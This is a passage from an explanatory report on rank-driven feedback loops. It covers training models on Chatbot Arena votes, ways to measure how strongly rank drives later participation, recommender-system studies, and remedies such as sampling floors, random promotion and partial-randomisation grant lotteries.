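The win rate more than doubled, but the exam score did not improve. About three quarters of the gain came from the first 30%, so a developer with a moderate amount of data may get most of the benefit. If so, extra data would help the leaders less than it would help a newcomer with none.

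Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the gain is not evidence about the live ranking. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with human preferences on the site. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, and it may not hold for a model trained on this kind of request. Arena later found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, although GPT-4o was not judging its own answers here. The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it suggests only that the copies did not gain academic knowledge. They may still have become more helpful to people who use chatbots elsewhere.

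Arena itself has provided better evidence that training on votes can raise a model's live rank. In October 2026 it reported that training on 5 million of its votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, had lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live ranking. The experiment concerns images, and the votes were only part of the method. FLUX.2-dev is an open-weight model, so the votes can also help a competing developer catch up if it can get them.

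Developers had already tuned models for these voters. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added Meta's public release.

Weighting the battles can't undo any of this. If training on past votes raises a model's win rate from 50% to 60%, visitors really do prefer its answers more often, and it scores higher under any schedule of battles. Whether that is a distortion depends on how closely Arena's visitors resemble the people who will use the model. The site limits requests to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents, and a sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. A model tuned to such requests is ranked correctly for what Arena's visitors like, but its rank may be too high for a company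 that wants to process contracts.

Past votes now also influence the ranking more directly. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes AutoEvals, launched in July 2026, which rank models using software trained on millions of visitors' preferences. In a test, Arena trained the software on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released later. The resulting order had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the order from live votes. Taste on the site is therefore stable enough that a developer with enough old votes could train a model to please future voters.

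The software picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points. Many of the top models are closer together than that, so ranking them still requires new human votes. The software might also score a model too low if visitors would like it for reasons that the old votes don't reflect.

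## How to measure the loop

Competitors can have very unequal numbers of comparisons without a feedback loop. A chess organiser who invites the same ten celebrities to every event gives them far more games than anyone else, but would invite them even if they ranked last. Measuring a loop therefore involves four separate quantities: how unevenly comparisons are spread across competitors, how strongly rank affects who takes part in the next round, how much the results would differ if the contest started again, and how much the loop reduces accuracy.

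### How unevenly competitors share the comparisons

Suppose 100 competitors take part in 1,000 pairwise comparisons, which makes 2,000 appearances. Under uniform sampling, the top ten would get about 200 of these. If they get 600, their share is 30% instead of 10%.

The top ten should be the competitors who ranked highest before each round, not those who appeared most often. Even if the organiser draws everyone at random, the ten who appear most often will collect about 280 appearances by chance.

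The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality used earlier for the picture experiment, summarises the whole distribution in one number between 0 and 1. If competitor *i* appears $n_i$ times, there are $N$ competitors and the average number of appearances is $\bar n$, then

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |n_i-n_j|}{2N^2\,\bar n}$$

The Gini coefficient of appearances is the average gap in appearances between two competitors, divided by twice the average number of appearances. If the top ten of 100 competitors share 600 appearances equally and the other 90 share 1,400 equally, the coefficient is 0.20.

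Chance alone produces some inequality. With 1,000 comparisons drawn at random, the coefficient is about 0.12, and with 10,000 it is about 0.04. A newer ranking therefore looks more unequal than an older one, even if the organiser treats everyone alike.

The calculation must also include competitors who never appear. If 50 competitors appear 40 times each and the other 50 never appear, the coefficient is 0.5, but it drops to 0 if the organiser leaves out the absent 50.

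The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on who gets the extra comparisons. It would be the same if the bottom ten had the 600 appearances, and it would also rise if the organiser concentrated comparisons on competitors near a cutoff, as in active ranking.

### How strongly rank drives the next round

Loop strength is the slope $\beta$ in the earlier formula, the effect of rank on taking part with skill held fixed. The obvious way to estimate it is to fit a line to the competitors' current ranks and their appearances in the next round. But nobody observes skill, so the line also picks up the effect of skill on taking part. On average, the fitted slope is

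$$\hat\beta=\beta+\gamma\,\delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of one point of skill on the chance of taking part, and $\delta$ is the average difference in skill between last place and first. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, coaches recommend strong players so that each point of skill adds 0.05, and the difference in skill is 3 points. The fitted slope is then 0.35, and it would be 0.15 even if rank had no effect at all. Adding each competitor's estimated score to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because the rank comes from that score.

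*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) demonstrates this error with an experiment by the travel site Expedia, which showed some visitors its usual list of hotels and others a list in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches. In the random lists, a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether those who clicked went on to book. In Expedia's own lists, position seemed to affect both, because Expedia puts the most suitable hotels at the top. The later journal version puts the average effect of position at $1.92, while estimates made without an experiment had gone as high as $35.

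### Removing the effect of skill

An organiser of comparisons can use a similar design by sampling a randomly chosen control group of competitors at the same rate whatever their rank. Any link between rank and participation in this group comes from skill or from the competitors' own choices. If the slope of participation against rank is 0.15 in the control group and 0.35 among everyone else, the organiser's use of rank accounts for the difference of 0.2.

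This comparison doesn't measure how much more readily competitors enter after a success, because they do so in both groups. Measuring that part of the loop requires random differences in success itself, such as the luck that puts some applicants just above a grant cut-off and others just below it.

A control group can also show how long an effect lasts. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It promoted them only between 1 and 5 a.m., to a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once one had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18% of the treated group received such a video, compared with 2% of the control group.

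The treated group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the promotion ended. The researchers conclude that the recommender had learned from people's reactions and was showing them more celebrity content. Random assignment establishes the lasting effect, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct and includes changes in the kinds of videos the platform recommended.

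In a ranking, a place given to one competitor is usually taken from another, which distorts the comparison between boosted and unboosted competitors. If the organiser boosts half of the competitors and raises their chance of taking part by 9 percentage points, the other half lose 9 points, so the difference between the groups is 18 points, twice the real gain. If the organiser boosts only 10% of competitors and their chance rises by the same 9 points, the others lose one point each and the difference is 10 points, close to the real gain.

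An organiser whose software chooses the competitors can avoid the regression by recording each competitor's chance of selection. Anyone can then rerun the selection rule with a competitor moved to a different place and see how its chance changes. If the chance is 10% in last place and 30% in first, the rule adds 0.2 to loop strength, whatever the competitor's skill.

The recorded chances also help to estimate what uniform sampling would have shown, provided that unlikely appearances get more weight, as rare battles do on Arena. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) applies related reasoning to recommendations. A system that recommends at random has no loop, and other systems can avoid one by estimating how their recommendations affect the ratings they receive.

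Parallel runs, like the eight worlds of the Music Lab, remove the effect of skill by comparing each competitor with itself. Suppose luck puts a competitor 80% of the way up the ranking in one run, where it has a 26% chance of taking part. In another run it is 30% of the way up and has a 16% chance. Its skill is the same in both, so the loop strength is 0.10/0.5, or 0.2. This figure includes the effects of the organiser's choices and the competitor's own. People remember earlier runs, so the method suits texts and AI models better than job applicants.

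An organiser with none of these can still try to separate the two effects in a record that shows the order of events. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016), in *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, assume that a member's chance of gaining the next link in a network is proportional to

$$A_k \times \eta_i$$

Here $A_k$ depends only on the number of links *k* the member already has, and $\eta_i$ is the member's attractiveness, called fitness. Ignoring differences in fitness made the error in the estimate of $A_k$ about four times as large in one simulation and ten times as large in another. A record of posts on Facebook users' walls from 2007 to 2009 showed both effects, but fitness mattered more. The effect of existing posts also levelled off on walls that already had many.

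The method assumes that fitness never changes. If success improves a competitor's skill, the estimate will wrongly attribute at least some of the improvement to popularity.

### Differences between runs and added error

Parallel runs also show how much luck affects the outcome. A simple measure is the average difference between a competitor's final places in two runs. Noisy results make runs differ even without a loop, so the organiser needs to compare this difference with the one from runs that use uniform sampling and the same number of comparisons. Estimates from a few runs are rough, and the estimated standard deviation of a competitor's place is typically off by about a third with five runs and a quarter with ten.

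Runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. For each competitor,

$$\text{average squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

where the variance describes the spread between runs and the bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true score. Suppose a competitor has a true score of 1.0, and three runs give it 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7. The average squared error is 0.277, of which 0.25 comes from the bias. Repeating the contest reveals the variance, but finding the bias requires a true score.

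The error a loop adds is the ranking's error minus the error of a ranking built from the same number of uniformly sampled comparisons. Ahnert and colleagues could measure errors directly because they set the skill scores themselves. For real competitors, the organiser needs a benchmark, such as a large separate set of comparisons chosen without looking at earlier results.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* simulates random pairing and Swiss pairing, an adaptive method, but not extra sampling of leaders. The simulations had 100 items and 1,000 comparisons. The estimates were close to the true scores with random pairs, but with Swiss pairing strong items tended to score too high and weak ones too low. Every item appeared equally often in both cases, so the Gini coefficient of appearances was 0 and measuring concentration would not have revealed the error.

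The same paper reanalyses judgements of 150 English essays. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.65 after adaptive judging and 1.77 after random judging, with about 14 judgements per essay in each case. Combining all the judgements, about 31 per essay, gave 1.52. Adaptive pairing therefore made the essays look about three times as different as they did in the combined data. Different judges did the adaptive and random judging, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

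### What recommender studies measure

Researchers have measured loops most often in recommender systems. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a loop for each of three recommendation algorithms, starting with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, the algorithm learned from the ratings so far and gave every user a list of films. The researchers then simulated each user's choice, with films near the top more likely to be chosen, and added it to the data.

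With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the share of films that appeared on anyone's list fell. The mechanism is simple. If $D$ ratings exist, the users add $K$ more, and the recommended films are more popular than the average rated film by $\theta$, the average popularity in the data rises by about

$$\frac{K\,\theta}{D+K}$$

If 6,040 new choices join a million ratings and the recommended films have 500 more ratings than average, the average rises by about 3 ratings per round. The next round's program learns from data in which popular films have a slightly larger share of the ratings.

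Mansoury and colleagues calculated how far each user's mix of genres had moved from its starting point. Women were 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings, and their mix had moved further than men's. Their recorded tastes also drifted towards those of the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings. These are changes in the data the system learns from, not in what women actually like.

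Part of the difference may arise because women started with an average of 144 ratings each and men with 174, so the same number of new films changes a woman's profile more. The simulation also had no control group with random recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the drift the loop caused.

*CoSimRec* (2026) includes a random recommender in its simulations of how much groups of coordinated accounts can increase the exposure of the items they promote. The gain was close to 0 under random recommendation and 0.47 when the program ranked music by popularity. These figures can't be carried over from the simulator to real platforms.

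The choice of comparison can reverse a study's conclusion. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm, with eight recommenders. They varied the chance that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing alone (the adoption rate) from 0 to 1. They calculated one Gini coefficient for how all purchases or plays are spread across all items, and another for how each user's choices are spread across the items that user has chosen.

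At the end of the Amazon simulations, overall concentration was generally higher when adoption was higher. With one recommender, it rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed little. But each user's own choices were more evenly spread at higher adoption, clearly on Last.fm and slightly on Amazon. This combination of more varied individual choices and a more concentrated market is called the diversity paradox.

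When Barlacchi and colleagues instead followed users over time at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell with every recommender. They therefore call the gain in diversity seen when comparing adoption rates illusory. But comparing adoption rates at the same moment measures the effect of recommendations, because a rate of 0 serves as the control, while following users over time captures changes from any cause. Since diversity fell similarly at all adoption rates, the cause may be how the simulated users choose without recommendations. Most of the items they consider are popular or ones they have chosen before.

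The individual measure also covers only items a user has already chosen, so a listener can seem more adventurous by playing old favourites more evenly, without trying anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues found this with one recommender on Last.fm.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attempted something harder. They tried to separate a recommender's influence from users' own preferences using only a finished table of ratings. They assume that the system recommends items similar to those a user has rated, that users follow it at a constant rate $\alpha$, and that its influence never dominates their own tastes. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into patterns of taste, each with a strength $\sigma$. Under these assumptions, the strength of a pattern before the recommender's influence was

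$$\sigma_{\text{true}}=\frac{\sqrt{1+4\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}-1}{2\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{obs}}}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the correction hardly changes a weak pattern of strength 0.1 but shrinks a strong one from 2 to 0.78. Recommendations amplify the patterns that many users already share, so the correction reduces those most. Ratings that stand out after the correction count as influenced by the recommender.

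By this measure, the share of ratings influenced by a recommender was 4% to 5% in two sets from Jester, a joke collection that had no recommender, and 27% in ratings from Netflix. It rose from 28% to 38% across three sets of increasing size from the film site MovieLens. Sinha and colleagues also scored two sets from the Music Lab at 11% and 15%. They describe the first as having no download counts, but the two sets contain 7,149 and 7,192 people, together all 14,341 participants. The sets therefore seem to be the two full experiments, and the higher score belongs to the one that listed popular songs first.

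However, the correction shrinks a strong pattern whether recommendations or shared tastes created it. Beer and wine ratings scored higher than food ratings, and Sinha and colleagues suspect that real qualities such as a wine's age may explain this. As with the Pólya urn, we can't tell the two causes apart from a single finished record without strong assumptions.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) searched 347 records and found only 24 studies that tested a remedy while the system kept learning from its own results. Of these, 13 measured only performance, such as clicks, four measured only fairness and seven measured both. Among the seven studies that tested their remedy only on live users, six measured performance alone. A remedy can raise clicks and still leave a few items with most of the attention, so performance measures alone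 are weak evidence that the loop became weaker. The field also lacks shared simulators, which makes it hard to compare remedies.

### What an organiser must record

Many of these difficulties arise because researchers have only the results. An organiser can avoid them by recording the following from the first round:

| Record | What it makes measurable |
|---|---|
| Every comparison, with its time, competitors, judge, task and verdict | Concentration, and changes in the mix of tasks |
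| The full ranking before each round, including retired competitors | The link between rank and later appearances |
| Each competitor's and each pair's chance of selection, with every change to the rule | The organiser's part of loop strength |
| Everyone eligible, every invitation and every refusal | The part that comes from self-selection |
| Which comparisons the software drew at random | The error that the loop adds |

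Invitations matter because a competitor must first be invited and then accept. Suppose the organiser invites the leader to 30% of rounds and the last-placed competitor to 10%, and they accept 90% and 50% of their invitations. The leader then takes part in 27% of rounds and the last-placed competitor in 5%, a gap of 22 percentage points. If the last-placed competitor also accepted 90%, the gap would be 18 points, so four of the 22 points come from its lower acceptance rate.

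Even a small set of random comparisons is useful if the organiser doesn't use it to calculate the scores. In the contest with 1,000 comparisons, 100 random ones would give each competitor only two appearances on average, too few to score anyone, but enough to test the ranking as a whole. If the scores predict that the higher-ranked competitor will win 75% of these comparisons and it wins only 60%, the gap is more than three standard errors, so the ranking exaggerates the differences between competitors.

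## How to weaken the loop

An organiser can weaken a loop when choosing competitors for a round, when showing a list to users, when people decide whether to enter, and when pairing competitors and adding up old results. Fixing one step often leaves the others unchanged.

### Sampling

The simplest remedy is a sampling floor. The organiser fills some of the slots in each round uniformly at random and the rest by rank (every comparison has two slots). If $\varepsilon$ is the uniform share, $N$ the number of competitors and $q_i$ the chance that the rank-based rule gives competitor *i*, its chance of filling any one slot is

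$$P_i=\frac{\varepsilon}{N}+(1-\varepsilon)\,q_i$$

With 100 competitors and a uniform share of 20%, the first term is 0.2%. No competitor's chance of filling a slot can fall below that, so each can expect at least 20 appearances in 10,000 slots. Loop strength drops to 80% of its old value because rank now affects only 80% of the slots.

The next table applies this to the rule with chances proportional to $e^{3x}$. The errors are BTL standard errors against evenly matched opponents whose scores are known.

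| Uniform share | First place: appearances | First place: error | Last place: appearances | Last place: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 314 | 0.11 | 16 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 271 | 0.12 | 32 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 207 | 0.14 | 58 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.20 |

The first 20% costs little. The leader's error grows by about 8%, while the error in last place shrinks by almost a third.

Twenty appearances is only an average. A competitor whose chance is exactly 0.2% will get ten or fewer about once in a hundred times, so handing out the uniform slots in rotation is safer. The floor is also slow to correct a bad start. If a competitor with an even chance of winning each comparison loses its first five and then gets 20 more, its win ratio will be 40% on average.

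The floor also needs a suitable scoring rule. If the ranking counts wins, then with a 20% floor the last-placed competitor in the table can collect at most about 32 wins, while a leader that wins only half its comparisons gets about 136. Ranking by win ratio or a BTL fit lets the last-placed competitor climb.

Some competitors really are weak, and a floor on exposure forces people to look at them. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example in which a platform recommends one creator to each of 210 users. Two groups of 100 users each value Creator 1 at 0.9. A group of ten values Creator 2 at 0.9 and Creator 1 at 0.2. Hardly anyone wants Creator 3. Creators tend to quit if fewer than 10% of users see them.

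In the example, if everyone gets their favourite, the total value is 189, but only 5% of users see Creator 2, who leaves. A floor of 15% for every creator keeps Creator 2 but also shows Creator 3 to about 32 people, which cuts the total to about 150. A floor in proportion to how much users value each creator also keeps Creator 2 at 15% and leaves a total of about 178. But the platform has to know how much users value each creator, which is what the ranking is meant to estimate. Even the proportional floor lowers the total by 11 points, compared with only 7 if Creator 2 leaves, so the case for it rests on the interests of the ten users who prefer Creator 2 or on the hope that Creator 2 will improve.

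Organisers can weaken the loop by choosing pairs according to how uncertain their results are, without regard to rank. Under the method that Chatbot Arena's organisers proposed in 2024, each comparison makes a pair less likely to be drawn again, so extra comparisons no longer lead to more of them. If the organiser calculates the variance directly from the results, however, a pair whose first five results all went the same way has a variance of zero, and the rule would never draw it again. Adding one imaginary win for each side solves this. The method also gives the same priority to separating 80th place from 81st as to separating first from second, so an organiser who needs only the best few does better with active ranking.

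Guaranteed trials protect newcomers, who arrive when the leaders already have long records. Arena did this when it gave new models extra weight until they had 3,000 votes. The organiser can work out beforehand what share of the slots the trials will take. If 40 newcomers arrive during 10,000 slots and each gets 50 appearances, they use a fifth of the slots. The guarantee also gives competitors with bad records a reason to come back under a new name, so the organiser has to limit how many entries each person or company can make.

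### Display

An eligible competitor can still go unseen on a list, so the minimum has to apply to visibility. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposed a way to do this for new pages in search engines, which rank low because they start with no visits.

One method splits the results into two lists: pages that no monitored user has visited yet, in random order, and the rest, in order of popularity. The search engine can keep the most popular page in first place. It then fills each later place with the next page from the unvisited list with 10% probability, and from the popularity list otherwise. With the top page fixed, the first ten results contain 0.9 unvisited pages on average.

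Random promotion helps each new page less when there are more unseen pages. With 1,000 searches a day and 100 unseen pages, each one appears in the first ten results about nine times a day. With 5,000 unseen pages, each appears about once every five or six days. In simulations by Pandey and colleagues, random promotion likewise helped more when pages lasted longer and fewer new ones arrived.

The standard simulation had 10,000 pages and 1,000 users. Randomising 10% of the places brought most of the possible gain in the average quality of the pages people visited, and promoting only unseen pages worked better than promoting pages of all kinds. Randomising wasn't needed if each page already got about 1,000 visits a day. Good established pages get fewer visits under this method because promoted pages push them down.

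They also ran a live test on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. Half of the users saw the items in order of popularity, and for the other half the site inserted new items just below 20th place. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group. The effect is large, but the test used a fixed position instead of the random ones the paper recommends. Each group's ranking also had only a single run, so luck may explain part of the difference. In the Music Lab experiments, runs of the same market differed a lot by chance.

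In this model, a page leaves the pool of unseen pages after its first monitored visit. One visit is enough because popularity in the model grows exactly in line with quality. An organiser learns much less from one comparison, so a ranking built from comparisons should keep promoting a newcomer until it has perhaps 25 results.

In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) designed a more structured form of exploration for a platform where every creator is new. Their simulated users see one creator at a time and follow only those who are better than everyone they already follow. A mediocre creator therefore gains followers mainly among people who haven't yet seen a better one. Equal exposure isn't enough to make this fair, because what each user saw before also matters.

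Their remedy assigns each ordered pair of creators to the same number of users, who see those two creators first, in that order. With 100 creators there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so 49,500 users are enough for five per pair. Once every user has seen both creators, the best creator has 990 followers, the worst has 495, and each creator has exactly five more than the next best. The platform can then go back to recommending by popularity.

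The researchers call an outcome fair to a creator if the creator ranks at least as high by followers as by quality. Each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of 20,000 runs. Without the two opening steps, the worst-treated creator got one in 57% of runs with recommendations by popularity and 58% with random ones. Users were just as satisfied.

These results assume that everyone agrees on quality and judges it without error. For cases where users make errors, the researchers derive a group size large enough to give the better of two creators a 95% chance of ending with more followers. Their formula gives 22 users per ordered pair of creators if users judge correctly 90% of the time, and 140 if they judge correctly 75% of the time. For 100 creators, that is about 218,000 users in the first case and 1.4 million in the second.

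The remedy also has to come early. Jaoua and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 film-noir titles, starting from larger and larger shares of the real rating history on the film site MovieLens. With less than 5% of the history, more than 70% of outcomes were still fair. At 5.3%, the remedy did no better than recommending by popularity or at random, and beyond that it did worse than popularity. At 8.9%, it harmed the lowest-quality films most. Some errors in this model are permanent. For example, if every user already follows the best and the third-best creator, nobody will ever follow the second-best.

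### Entry

A floor on invitations does nothing for people who have stopped entering, because they get no comparisons however many invitations the organiser sends. Essays and AI models can't refuse, so the organiser can keep them in the pool.

Research funders have tried to change who enters by drawing lots among applicants of similar quality. A lottery makes the first success partly random, but the winners still get money, time and a line on their CV, and the experiments on Kickstarter and Epinions showed that even randomly assigned success leads to more success. A lottery weakens the loop only if losing a draw discourages people less than losing on merit, or if later committees give less weight to a win by lottery.

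There is good evidence that many applicants near the funding line are interchangeable. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of Australian grants in which 59% of the 620 funded applications would sometimes have failed with different reviewers. Wang's own data show that a lottery's pool mustn't be too wide. Among 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, choosing extra papers by their average review score led to more citations two years later than drawing lots among all of them. Funders usually draw only among applications that have passed a quality check, so this finding doesn't count directly against their lotteries.

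*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the common lottery design, which gives every application above a threshold the same chance, can fund a weak proposal and reject a clearly better one. Some designs are also unstable. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a tiny change in one review can switch them from a fixed choice to a draw among all applicants.

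Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality check. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications per round rose from about 600 to more than 1,100. The share from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025; Emond works at the Academy) compares applicants to the scheme with applicants to two of the Academy's fellowships, before and after the lottery began. It finds about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers, so the lottery probably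 drew in people who had not been applying.

Another British funder, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), draws lots only for proposals just below its top tier, so the lottery can't undo bias in the scores that decide which proposals enter it. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) reports that the share of applicants from ethnic minorities rose from 6.5% to 9.7%, and the share who declared a disability from 1.7% to 5.8%. NERC could not attribute either change to the lottery, because the pool of eligible people and NERC's other diversity work had also changed. The gaps in success rates narrowed slightly, partly because of a lucky draw. It left a gap of about 9 percentage points between white applicants and others, while an average draw would have left about 12.

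A German foundation for university teaching held a lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 round, in which 6,033 people sent in a short outline. The foundation drew 500 of them to write a full proposal, and reviewers chose 152 projects. An outline took an applicant and collaborators about 11 hours and a full proposal about 72, so most unsuccessful applicants were spared the longer task. The researchers estimated the total cost at €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing had written a full proposal. Women's share of applicants rose from 40.8% in 2022 to about 45%, and their share of awards rose from 38% to about 47%. However, the foundation accepted applications on a first-come, first-served basis in 2022, so the gain may come from ending the race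 to apply rather than from the lottery.

These figures don't establish whether lotteries change who applies *again*, because they count applicants and awards, not unsuccessful applicants who reapply. The closest evidence is an anecdote from the Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, who told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that unsuccessful applicants could now tell their universities they had passed the quality test and missed out in the draw.

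Better evidence on whether people return after a rejection comes from a trial by Bohnet, Chai and colleagues, which randomly divided 1,386 finalists who had just missed out on senior jobs into three groups. One group received nothing special, one received information meant to raise their confidence, and in the third group women also learned that the organisation was committed to gender diversity. Both messages closed the gap between men's and women's reapplication rates. In the third group, women reapplied more, by 10.9 percentage points (nearly 30%). In the confidence-only group, men reapplied less, so measuring only the gap would make both messages look successful.

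Encouragement can also bring in people who are less prepared. In a trial with 3,945 graduate students, two personal emails raised applications to a statistics conference, but the conference accepted a smaller share of the women who had received them than of the women who hadn't. The researchers think this is because fewer of the encouraged women asked for supporting letters.

Two ongoing trials are directly testing whether the information applicants receive affects whether they apply for research grants again. *Staying in the game* (Cairo, 2025) varies what the Lundbeck Foundation tells rejected applicants and will measure actual reapplication until the end of 2028. *Reapplication for science funding* gives about 1,000 people tailored information about their proposals and checks after one and two years whether they have applied again. Vincent Traag, who worked on the comparison of six funders,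 suggests telling near-misses how close they came and offering them bridge funding (Times Higher Education, *Help 'near miss' researchers reapply for funding, says study*, 2025). Bridge funding would also replace some of the resources they would have gained by winning.

Funders can also restrain winners. Under the British Academy's *2026-27 Small Research Grants FAQs*, nobody who holds one of its small grants may apply for another. The rule leaves more room for other applicants but doesn't cover grants from other funders.

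When judges leave, an organiser can give more weight to the remaining members of their group. In the earlier example, half of B's supporters stopped voting and A's share of the votes rose from 56% to 65%. Counting each remaining B supporter's votes twice brings A's share back to 56%. The organiser needs to know how many judges have left, and the method fails once the whole group has gone.

### Pairing and memory

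Adaptive pairing can keep early winners and early losers apart, which leaves their first results untested. Reserving some comparisons for pairs from different parts of the ranking weakens this effect. Suppose 100 equally good essays meet in 50 first-round pairs, and the software then arranges 450 more comparisons. If a fifth of those match a first-round winner with a first-round loser, the losers will win about 45 of the 90, and the winners' lead in a BTL fit will settle at about 0.75 instead of growing without limit. More such matches shrink it further. However, the organiser learns little from comparing competitors who really are far apart.

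Decay reduces the weight of old results. If every result loses 1% of its weight per round, it counts half as much after 69 rounds. This helps when skill or the mix of tasks changes, but it also limits precision. A competitor compared once per round never has the equivalent of more than about 200 comparisons, so its error is at least 0.14, while one compared every tenth round is limited to about 20, for an error of at least 0.45.

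Decay alone doesn't help a competitor who has dropped out of the sample. Five losses at half weight still give a win ratio of zero. A BTL fit with a penalty on extreme scores works better, because the penalty has more influence as the old results lose weight. With the penalty used earlier (a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1) and average opponents, five losses give a score of about −1.2 when they are fresh and about −0.5 once their weight has dropped to a quarter. The competitor moves back towards the middle, where a rank-based rule is more likely to choose it. The chess rating system Glicko gets a similar result by increasing the uncertainty in a player's rating during a period without games. Combined with sampling by uncertainty, this would bring absent players back into the sample.

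A reset goes further and returns everyone to the same score, as many online games do at the start of a season. It removes accumulated leads but not the rule that produced them, so a new leader can emerge by luck in the same way. Restarting a Pólya urn only draws another final share from the same distribution. Averaging four seasons would cut the standard deviation of that share from 29 percentage points to about 14, so resets help most if the organiser keeps each season's records and ranks by the average.

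Many organisers prefer a partial reset, which moves every score halfway to the mean. A lead of 1 becomes 0.5, and the leader's predicted chance of winning falls from 73% to 62%. But the order stays the same, so sampling that depends only on rank remains just as unequal. Competitors can overtake more easily, but only if they get to play. Past winners also keep the skill, money or reputation they have gained, whatever kind of reset is used.

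### Trade-offs

The drawback of most of these remedies is that users see more of the weaker competitors. In the example with 100 competitors, a 20% floor raises the bottom half's share of slots from 18% to 24%. An organiser can avoid this by having paid judges make the uniform comparisons, if the judges' taste is close enough to the public's.

The ranking also becomes less certain at the top. To give the leader its original 314 appearances and keep the 20% floor, the organiser would need about 16% more comparisons in total. The loss of precision may be acceptable when the top competitors are far apart. On Arena, where 15 points separated first place from tenth, even a small loss can make the order unclear.

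The other danger is overcorrection, which is more likely with some remedies than others. A sampling floor can't make loop strength negative, because at worst it becomes uniform sampling. Extra slots for low-ranked competitors, long guarantees for newcomers and bans on past winners can all push it below zero, so that a competitor gets more chances by doing badly. Oversampling a group can also scatter its members to both ends of the ranking. FA\*IR and Fairness-Aware PageRank overcorrect if the organiser wrongly assumes that two groups are equally good. Like reweighting, they change the next round's comparisons only if the organiser samples from the corrected ranking.

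A remedy that works in the first round may not last, so it needs repeated checks. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining. The organiser should aim for rank to have no effect on the next round among equally skilled competitors. Giving every competitor the same number of comparisons is a poor target, because the organiser may have good reasons to compare some more often.

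### Which remedy reaches which cause

| Cause of the loop | Remedies that reach it | Remedies that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser samples leaders more often | Sampling floor, sampling by uncertainty, trials for newcomers | Messages to rejected applicants, a reset followed by the same rule |
| Users choose from the top of a list | Random promotion, structured exploration while the platform is new | A floor on eligibility that leaves positions unchanged |
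| The ranking counts wins | Win ratio or BTL fit, together with a floor | A floor alone |
| Pairing separates early winners from early losers | Comparisons across the whole ranking | More comparisons between neighbours |
| Losers give up and winners come back eagerly | Messages and feedback after a rejection, limits on current winners, perhaps lotteries | Sampling floors, decay, reweighting |
| People never enter at all | Cheaper first applications, perhaps lotteries | Sampling floors, messages to past applicants |
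| Success brings money, practice or better training data | Bridge funding for near-misses, limits on holding several awards | Sampling floors, resets, reweighting |
| Judges favour names they know | Hiding names and ranks until the verdict | Sampling floors, more votes from the same judges |
| Judges with minority tastes leave | More weight for those who remain, a service that suits them better | More votes from the majority |
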